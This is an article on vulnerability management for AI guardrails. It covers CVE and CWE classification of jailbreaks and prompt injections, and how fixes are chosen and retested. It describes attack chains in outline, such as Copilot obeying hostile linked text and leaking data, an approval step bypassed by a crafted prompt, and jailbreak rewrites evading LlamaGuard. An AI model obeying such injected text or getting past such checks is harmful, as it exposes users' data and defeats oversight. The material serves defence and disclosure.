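The exclusion of jailbreaks is easier to defend, because many of them don't affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of anyone's data or systems. Minutes of the CVE Board's October 2025 meeting support part of this approach. A working group that had drafted guidance on when AI flaws should get CVEs emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA similarly considers a model to be behaving as expected when an attack extracts its training data, so developers have to add protections to the surrounding system.

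This reasoning fits a chatbot's underlying model better than a guardrail. A language model has many uses, and a supplier that offers one isn't promising to protect anything. A classifier sold to block prompt injection has a single purpose, so "the model behaved as expected" is a poor answer if it misses most attacks. The supplier can still argue that detection is imperfect, but it then has to state how often the classifier fails.

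In August 2024, the CVE Program told CNAs not to count detection bypasses as vulnerabilities unless, for example, the product "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". The current rules no longer include that example, only the examples of fundamentally ineffective techniques and flawed implementations.

The older wording favoured reporters who could cite a sales page, while the newer wording requires them to know more about how the detector works or how badly it performs. A supplier's claims still matter, because CNAs must consider them when judging whether a product violated a security policy. The changes aren't retroactive, so an old CVE for a detector may be a poor precedent for a new one.

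### Learned detectors already on record

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates vulnerability reports between finders and suppliers and publishes notes about them. In August 2019 it published note VU#489481 on Cylance's antivirus, which used machine learning to recognise malicious files. Researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber had found a general method that made the product rate most of the malicious files they tried as harmless. Cylance replied that the method bypassed only one component of the product and issued an update.

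Cylance replied with much the same argument that guardrail owners make about their other layers. That argument may have been correct, but a method that works on most malicious files goes far beyond the ordinary misses customers expect. CERT/CC had good reason to publish a note even though no one had reported a conventional programming error.

A flaw in Proofpoint's email filter received an identifier, CVE-2019-20634. The filter put its scores in email headers, and researchers used them to train a copy of the classifier and learn what the original would accept. This case is easier to classify because Proofpoint could fix the leak without improving the classifier's detection of hostile email. A guardrail that returns exact scores to strangers could have the same flaw.

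CERT/CC went much further in March 2020 with note VU#425163, which covers classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network step by step to reduce its errors. CERT/CC warned that an attacker who can influence such a classifier's input can cause it to misclassify. There is no single product to fix, and CERT/CC recommended defence in depth, among other measures.

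Most AI guardrails are neural networks, so CERT/CC's note already covers them. A new report of a misclassified prompt adds little unless it includes the guardrail's name, how often the method works, and what an attacker can reach. The note is a useful warning to developers, but a guardrail's owner can't cite it to show that a particular failure was acceptable.

CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) applies the same kind of record to chatbots. Two people each reported a jailbreak that worked on several companies' products with almost identical wording. The note lists ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot as affected by both, and Meta's by one. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but warned that the risk was greater because they worked on so many services.

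CERT/CC published the note on 25 April 2025, 50 days after it contacted most of the companies. According to the note, various suppliers had provided statements and changed their services. But its list of seven companies contains only one statement, from DeepSeek, which called the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack", not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The list marks DeepSeek as not affected by the first jailbreak, although the note's description names it as affected. The other six companies have the status "unknown".

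A customer who read the CERT/CC note would learn that a shared weakness existed, but not whether their chatbot still had it. The note contains no success rates or CVE identifier. A CVE entry might not have helped, because the CVE programme's rules normally call for separate identifiers when products don't share vulnerable code. CERT/CC would have needed evidence about eight products, and most of the companies it contacted hadn't sent a statement.

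Picklescan, an open-source tool that checks AI model files for hidden code that would run when someone loads them, has a clearer set of records. It uses rules instead of a learned classifier, and researchers have obtained several CVEs since 2025 for ways to evade it. Some involve files that the scanner reads differently from the software that loads the model. CVE-2025-1716, however, involves a coverage gap, because a dangerous function was missing from the scanner's list.

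Antivirus customers get new signatures automatically and without a CVE, but picklescan's users have to install a new version, and anyone with a version older than 0.0.21 still lacks the entry. A CVE gives them a reason to update. The same cause can therefore merit a CVE in one product and not in another, depending on how the fix reaches users.

### What the weakness labels mean

A CVE record has to state the type or cause of the vulnerability and should use a CWE entry to do so. Three entries can apply to a guardrail:

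| Entry | What went wrong | When it fits a guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | An automated recognition system mishandled an input that someone had altered to fool it | The classifier read the right text and misjudged it |
| CWE-693 | A protection was missing, insufficient or not applied everywhere | The application skipped the guardrail on one route, or relied on it too heavily |
| CWE-1427 | The product built a prompt from outside text in a way that let the model take it for an instruction | A prompt injection changed what the model did |

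CWE-693 is too broad to be informative by itself, and MITRE discourages its use when a more specific entry fits. One incident can also involve more than one weakness. If a hostile email gets past a classifier and then redirects an assistant, the classifier's error belongs under CWE-1039 and the assistant's under CWE-1427. A CVE record can list both, which would help readers see that improving the classifier fixes only part of the problem.

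A label doesn't determine whether something is a vulnerability, and the records for CWE-1427 vary widely. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 29 of them in November 2026. One of these, CVE-2026-126767, is for a chat assistant in a product called OpsTree REMS that could reveal its hidden system prompt. The security company VulnCheck assigned the identifier on the grounds that the prompt could help someone prepare further attacks. Microsoft doesn't treat such a disclosure as a vulnerability, and Anthropic publishes its system prompts. Someone who reports a system prompt leak could therefore get a CVE from one organisation and a rejection from another.

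Another CWE-1427 record, in GCVE, concerns Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. A crafted prompt could bypass the step in which a person approves an action, and an attacker might then run code on the agent's computer. This is a much stronger case than the leaked system prompt, because the approval step was supposed to work every time and Amazon offers a specific fix, upgrading to version 0.8.5.

PointGuard AI's *Millie Chatbot Prompt Injection Vulnerability (CVE-2026-4399)* describes a CVE for a chatbot guardrail bypass that might expose restricted data. PointGuard AI sells AI security products, so it has an interest in presenting such flaws as serious. But the CVE shows that CNAs sometimes record guardrail bypasses, despite the general exclusion for imperfect detection. Whether an evasion gets an identifier can depend on which CNA receives the request.

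### Proposals for a broader record

*On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), written before chatbots were common, is a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. It distinguishes a flaw in a learning algorithm, which many products can share, from a flaw in one trained model. It then follows both kinds through discovery, receipt of the report, analysis, coordination with suppliers, disclosure and response.

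Their main argument is that identifiers could improve communication. Academics already knew that attackers could fool classifiers, but had no clear way to tell the people who ran those systems. An identifier would put the finding in a catalogue that security teams already read, and would show researchers the practical questions those teams ask, such as which products are affected.

The records since then partly support them. The Proofpoint CVE identifies a product and a mistake, so a security team can ask the supplier about it. Security teams also see the general note on gradient descent, but it describes a property that almost every neural classifier has and that they can't remove. Identifiers seem to work better for flaws in a particular trained model than for flaws in an algorithm.

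The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is an open catalogue of AI failures that avoids some of the CVE Program's limits. It covers ethics and performance as well as security. An entry can concern a model or a dataset, and the problem doesn't have to involve a data breach or have a patch. For example, a guardrail that blocks one dialect far more often than another could have an AVID entry, although it probably wouldn't qualify for a CVE. But companies have built their patching routines around CVEs, so an AVID entry is less likely to reach the person who has to act.

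Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They use the word "flaw" so that people can report problems that don't meet the definition of a vulnerability. They recommend standard report forms, rules of conduct for researchers, and shared infrastructure for sending a report to every developer it may affect. They also want AI companies to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection for people who test in good faith.

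The last recommendation addresses the problem in CERT/CC's jailbreak note, where one method worked on eight services. But it conflicts with the rules of the biology bounties, whose participants need permission to tell anyone else. A shared centre could resolve this conflict by passing confidential details between companies and publishing only a short notice. The centre couldn't make companies reply, though. CERT/CC already coordinated the jailbreak report, and six of the seven companies it listed provided no statement.

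A broad scope would also bring in many more reports. The developers of the Core Rule Set took months to fix the findings from a three-week programme. A company that accepts every kind of flaw needs a standard form with fields for the success rate, the number of attempts and the consequence, so staff can find the urgent reports quickly.

### What an identifier achieves when there is no version to patch

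Security teams commonly use a CVE to look up which software versions are vulnerable and then update them. This also works for a classifier that developers download, because each retrained model can have a version number, and developers with an older copy can learn from the CVE that they should replace it. Mindgard's disclosures about free classifiers would have been easier to act on as CVEs, whether or not the failures met the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability.

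A hosted guardrail can have a CVE record even though customers have no version to install. The CVE Program lets CNAs identify an affected product by date, as in the Proofpoint record, and recommends assigning identifiers whether or not a fix exists. If an owner retrained its classifier on 1 March, the CNA could record that the evasion worked before then. Customers could then search their earlier logs for signs of an attack.

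The date of a fix is less reliable for a classifier than for ordinary software, because retraining may bring an old weakness back, while a corrected line of code normally stays corrected. "Fixed" may also mean only that the method now fails in 99% of attempts, as with the technique in Amazon's report. A useful record would therefore give the success rate before and after the fix, the number of attempts and the date of the latest test. The owner would have to repeat the test after each retraining and update the record if the result changed.

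The owner also has to decide what the identifier covers. Giving one to every successful prompt would fill the catalogue with variants that retraining might fix together. The CVE Program recommends separate identifiers for vulnerabilities that suppliers can fix independently, and a single identifier if the CNA isn't sure whether they can. For a classifier, this usually means one identifier for a method that works across many prompts, with new wordings added to the same record.

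An identifier is most useful when someone outside the company that owns the model has to act. For example, developers may have to replace a downloaded classifier, restrict what an agent can reach, or check whether anyone used the evasion against them. If the company has retrained a hosted guardrail and customers have nothing to change or check, a dated notice on its website would be nearly as useful. A universal jailbreak may still deserve a public identifier because other companies need to know to test for it, and the record can identify the problem without including the prompt.

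An identifier can also mislead. A customer who sees that there is an update for CVE-2025-32711, the EchoLeak record, may conclude that Copilot is safe from all hostile emails, when the update addressed one reported attack. A guardrail with no CVEs may be strong, or its supplier may classify every evasion as a model safety issue. Counting identifiers is a poor way to compare guardrails. A buyer would learn more by asking each supplier how many evasions it received last year, how it classified them and how many still work.

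## How to choose a fix

A fix has to match the cause of the evasion. Retraining a classifier won't help if the application sent it the wrong text, nor will correcting the application's code if the classifier misjudged the right text. The verdict on the cause also determines whose product has to change.

### Six possible responses

| Response | Cause it suits | Verdict it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
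| Correct the guardrail's code | A discrepancy, or a check that ran late or not at all | Software defect | Leaves the classifier's judgement as it was |
| Add examples and retrain | A judgement error or a coverage gap | Serious safeguard failure | May raise false alarms or weaken older defences |
| Lower the threshold | A judgement error with scores just below the threshold | Serious safeguard failure, as a stopgap | Raises false alarms on every subject |
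| Restrict what the protected system may do | Any cause, if a miss exposes data or actions | Vulnerability of the application | Makes the product less useful |
| Monitor and respond | Any cause, if the harm takes time | Serious safeguard failure, until a fix is ready | Comes too late for fast harms |
| Accept and document | A judgement error within the accepted rate | Expected miss | Goes out of date |

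An engineer can usually confirm that a code correction works, and the correction tends to change little else. An exception is a correction that makes a guardrail check texts it had been skipping, because the guardrail will also raise false alarms on some of them.

Retraining is the main remedy for an evasion method that works across many requests. One example is rarely enough, so the classifier's owner should write more using the same method. The training set also needs harmless texts that resemble the attack, or the classifier may learn to block both.

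Lowering the threshold takes minutes and is easy to reverse, but whether it helps depends on how the attack scores. Suppose a guardrail blocks anything that scores above 0.8. If most variants of the attack score between 0.7 and 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 will stop them, and the owner can measure the extra false alarms on ordinary traffic. If the variants score 0.05, as many harmless messages do, any threshold low enough to catch them would also block too many harmless messages.

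Restricting the system doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so it also works against attacks nobody has found yet. Monitoring suits slower harms, such as a long series of questions about a weapon, provided the owner decides beforehand which alerts matter and who will act on them.

An owner who accepts a miss should record the decision so that the next handler knows the miss wasn't forgotten. The record should include the guardrail's version and threshold, the attack's success rate, what the attacker gained, who accepted the risk, and what would reopen the case, such as publication of the method or a new tool that gives an agent more access.

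### Fixes that block only the reported example

The quickest fix is to add the reported text to a blocklist. This stops people from reusing it, which is worth doing if the text is public, but anyone who understands the method can write another version. Retraining on a single example can have the same weakness, and the owner won't notice if they retest with only the original text.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how much changing a prompt's form affects detection. They sent 100 harmful prompts to LlamaGuard-8B, a free guardrail from Meta, which caught 72% of them. They then rewrote every prompt with each of three published jailbreak methods, and LlamaGuard caught 50%, 20% and 12% of the rewritten prompts, respectively. An owner who blocked all 100 original prompts might still miss most of the rewritten ones.

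The same mistake is possible in an application that leaks data, because an owner can close one route and leave others open.

### The Copilot leaks after EchoLeak

After Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in 2025, it had to block three more attacks that could take private data out of Copilot. The security company Varonis disclosed all three. In each, the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and Copilot then followed an attacker's instructions.

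| Leak | Product | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Not given in the advisory | By 4 June 2026 |
| CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |

The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, published before CoSnitch became public, concludes that each disclosure bypassed protections that the previous fix should have established. The evidence for this is thin. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration* reports that, according to Varonis, Reprompt didn't affect enterprise customers. The January fix may therefore never have covered the product in which SearchLeak worked.

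CoSnitch is better evidence of an incomplete repair. Varonis reported it before the January patch for Reprompt, so its researchers didn't find it by looking for a way around that patch. But both attacks affected the consumer version of Copilot and began with one click, and Microsoft already had the CoSnitch report when it patched Reprompt. TechRadar reports that Microsoft addressed CoSnitch only in mid-August, about eight months after hearing of it. Fame Systems, a German IT company, mentions a quiet partial fix in February. That would fit the phrase "final fix" in *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data* (Kantra, 2026), but Microsoft doesn't mention an earlier repair in its advisory. Either way, the January patch left part of the problem unfixed.

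The delay mattered because other people could have found the flaw too. Microsoft credits three people with reporting CoSnitch, including one at Varonis and one at Microsoft. If they found it independently, an attacker might have too, although Microsoft recorded no exploitation.

In July 2025 Microsoft wrote that it looks at the general class of every reported issue, "including variants". After Reprompt, a spokesperson said the company had protected against the scenario described and was adding measures against similar techniques. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the SearchLeak advisory, states that Microsoft has "fully mitigated" the flaw and that customers don't need to do anything. The CoSnitch advisory uses the same wording. Neither advisory describes the repair, so outsiders can't check whether it covers more than the reported attack.

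An attack can be "fully mitigated" even if most of its cause remains. SearchLeak needed three weaknesses in sequence: Copilot obeyed hostile text, an output check ran too late, and a trusted Microsoft service passed the data on. Fixing any one would stop the attack, but an attacker could still use the other two in a different sequence. Engineers can fully fix the late check but, as David C of the NCSC argues, they may never be able to stop a language model from sometimes obeying hostile text.

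The most likely explanation is that Microsoft fixed specific faults as they came to light, while Copilot still combined a model that attackers can mislead with wide access to its users' data. The fixes were worth making, but they left in place the conditions for another leak. Microsoft classified both SearchLeak and CoSnitch as command injection, which is consistent with this explanation, but the category is too broad to prove it.

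OpenAI has had the same problem as Microsoft. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes an attack called ZombieAgent, which could get ChatGPT to leak data from connected services such as Gmail. A researcher reported it to OpenAI in September 2025, and OpenAI released a fix in mid-December.

A broader fix would be to treat any text that arrives through a link as untrusted, as eSecurity Planet recommends. Copilot could, for example, show the text to the user and wait for approval before acting on it. That would add a click for honest users, and some would approve without reading. Customers can also reduce what Copilot indexes. SearchLeak could reach anything the signed-in user could open, so a future leak can't expose files that an administrator has removed from Copilot's reach.

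### Guardrails that learn from new attacks

If retraining is the right response, the owner needs to know how quickly the classifier learns and what it forgets. Yang and colleagues studied both with AdaptiveGuard, a guardrail built on a small language model. It labels prompts as safe or unsafe and separately flags those that look different from its training data. The flagged prompts become new training examples.

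A test of two guardrails, AdaptiveGuard and LlamaGuard, used ten published jailbreak methods. For each method, the guardrail was trained on about 50 examples, one at a time, and tested on 50 others. AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of two examples, compared with four for LlamaGuard, though the slowest method took 38. Each update took about 0.6 seconds, so computing time is unlikely to delay a fix of this kind.

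The 50 test prompts contained different harmful requests but used the same published method as the training examples. The results therefore show that the guardrail could recognise a method after seeing it a few times. Yang and colleagues didn't test it against an adaptive attacker, who would rework the method after each update.

Forgetting in AdaptiveGuard depended on which parameters were retrained. Updating only a small set of added parameters gave a median F1 score of 85% on 954 ordinary prompts, and the score changed by no more than 0.4 points during training. Updating the whole model gave the same median detection of new attacks, but an F1 score of only 80%.

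These F1 scores say little about false positives. The test set had 640 harmful prompts and 314 harmless ones. For the harmful class,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of harmful prompts caught, FP the number of harmless prompts flagged and FN the number of harmful prompts missed. A guardrail that flagged every prompt would score 1,280 / 1,594, or 80.3%. If Yang and colleagues calculated F1 in this way, the fully retrained model did no better than a guardrail that blocks everything. A score of 85% could mean that AdaptiveGuard caught 74% of the harmful prompts without a single false alarm, or that it caught all of them and flagged about 70% of the harmless ones. The paper gives no false positive rate after the updates, which is the figure an owner would most need before installing one.

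Yang and colleagues also trained a single copy of AdaptiveGuard on all ten attack methods, one after another. It caught every test prompt when they used all the training examples, and 98% on average when they stopped training early. They conclude that it can still detect earlier attacks after learning new ones. By their description, however, they tested each method just after training on it. To measure forgetting, they would have to retest the first method after training on the tenth.

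Automatic learning could also train the guardrail on harmless prompts in real traffic. The reported accuracy implies that AdaptiveGuard flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts (3.5%) as unfamiliar. At that rate, a million ordinary messages would produce about 35,000 candidates for training. The experiment used only flagged prompts that were jailbreaks, but the guardrail's owner would have to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts, or the guardrail could learn to block customers who send unusual prompts.

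### Designs that limit the damage

Where a missed attack could expose data, developers can use ordinary code to limit what hostile text can make an agent do. Microsoft, other AI companies and research institutes have published design patterns for this, which Microsoft says can deterministically stop indirect prompt injection in specific scenarios.

In one such pattern, the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks for a summary of today's email, the agent plans to open the inbox, write a summary and show it to the user. A hostile email can still distort the summary, but it can't add a step that sends files to a stranger, because the code will run only the planned steps. The drawback is that the agent can't change its plan based on what it reads. A user who says "do whatever my manager's email asks" wants the email to determine the plan, which the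 pattern forbids.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, allows more flexibility by dividing the work between two models. One reads only the user's request and turns it into a short program. The other extracts facts from untrusted text but can't use tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

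Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in his last email. The second model finds the document's name in Bob's message. If an attacker has altered the message to name a confidential file, the software can detect that the name came from an email and that Bob has no right to read the file. It can then refuse to send the file or ask the user, even if nobody has recognised the email as hostile.

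CaMeL's protection depends on the quality of its rules, which someone has to write and maintain for each tool. Rules that are too strict make the agent refuse legitimate work, and frequent requests for approval may lead users to approve everything. CaMeL also doesn't stop hostile text from making an answer false. It suits an agent that handles private files or payments better than a chatbot where the possible harm is the answer itself. Microsoft acknowledges a similar drawback in its own products, which are less convenient when they ask for the user's consent.

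An owner can estimate how much the restrictions limit the agent by running a few hundred ordinary tasks with and without them. If the agent completes 90% of tasks without the restrictions and 75% with them, the owner can weigh that 15-point drop against the harm the restrictions prevent. The owner may also find that most of the drop comes from restricting one tool, which could stay available when the agent hasn't read any outside content.

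### Vassilev's advice

According to NIST, Vassilev recommends that red teams (people who attack a system with its owner's permission) constantly look for new hostile prompts, and that the owner keep updating the guardrails against what they find. The owner should also build "operational resilience", which means limiting the damage and recovering quickly when an attack succeeds.

Regular updates are meant to make attacks too resource-intensive, but Vassilev acknowledges that his theorem gives defenders no explicit guidance on how to update. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, two retraining methods stopped new attacks about equally well but affected ordinary prompts differently, which suggests that the choice of method matters.

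The advice doesn't depend on Vassilev's proof, but it includes no rule for when to stop adding restrictions. If each update adds 0.05 percentage points to the false positive rate, 20 updates will add one percentage point, or 10,000 more blocked messages per million harmless ones. Every update therefore needs a limit on false positives.

Resilience is especially important when a guardrail protects an agent. The owner should know in advance how to cut off the agent's access to a tool, which logs record what it sent, and who will tell the affected customers. If a company has to work this out during an attack, data may keep leaking for hours.

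### When to close a report

A retest should establish that the method no longer works at a tolerable rate, and that the fix hasn't moved the problem elsewhere. For a classifier, the following rule is demanding but practical. The owner closes the report only when all five conditions hold:

1. The original text fails, in the live product as well as in a test of the classifier alone.
2. New variants, spread across many requests and absent from the training data, show a success rate below a limit that the owner set beforehand.
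3. The false positive rate is no higher than before the fix, or someone responsible has approved a stated increase.
4. The guardrail still stops the attacks from earlier closed reports.
5. A tester who knows what changed has tried to rework the method, with at least as much time and access as the original finder had.

The limit in the second condition should depend on how many attempts an attacker gets. If the product bans accounts after ten attempts, and the owner accepts a 5% chance that an attacker succeeds before the ban, the limit is a success rate of about 0.5% per attempt. By the rule of three, the tester needs to try 600 variants (3 / 0.005) and see no successes.

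A few successes don't have to mean failure if the test is larger. For a limit of 1%, these are the numbers needed for 95% confidence:

| Variants that get through | Variants needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The tester should choose a row before testing. A tester who starts with 299 variants, sees one succeed and keeps adding more until the result looks acceptable will close too many reports. The variants also need to differ in ways that matter to the method.

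After retraining a model, the owner should measure false positives before counting successful variants. If the old version flagged 0.1% of ordinary messages, the owner should set the new version's threshold so that it also flags 0.1%, then run the variants. If they now get through, the retraining achieved little that lowering the old version's threshold wouldn't have. A sample of 50,000 harmless messages would produce about 50 false alarms at 0.1% and 100 at 0.2%, enough to notice a doubling. The owner should add several hundred harmless messages that resemble the attack, since a random sample may contain hardly any.

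The fifth condition guards against a fix that blocks only the reported method. If the finder spent 30 hours and the tester gets past the new version in two hours, the report should stay open. If the tester fails after 30 hours, the owner can close it and record the effort.

Software defects and application vulnerabilities need a stricter test, because their owners can guarantee the result. For a defect, the tester should send the attack by every route into the guardrail, and the report stays open if the guardrail fails to check the text even once. For an application, the tester should switch the guardrail off and let the hostile text in. If the agent still can't send the file, the developer can close the report regardless of how well the classifier performs.

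The next retraining may undo a fix, so closing a report isn't permanent. In Help Net Security, Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password manager company 1Password, recommends building attack tests into the release process so that they run automatically whenever a model, prompt or agent changes. The owner of a closed report can add its variants to these tests. If the variants start getting through again, the owner should reopen the original report, which already contains the cause, the consequences and the fix that stopped working.
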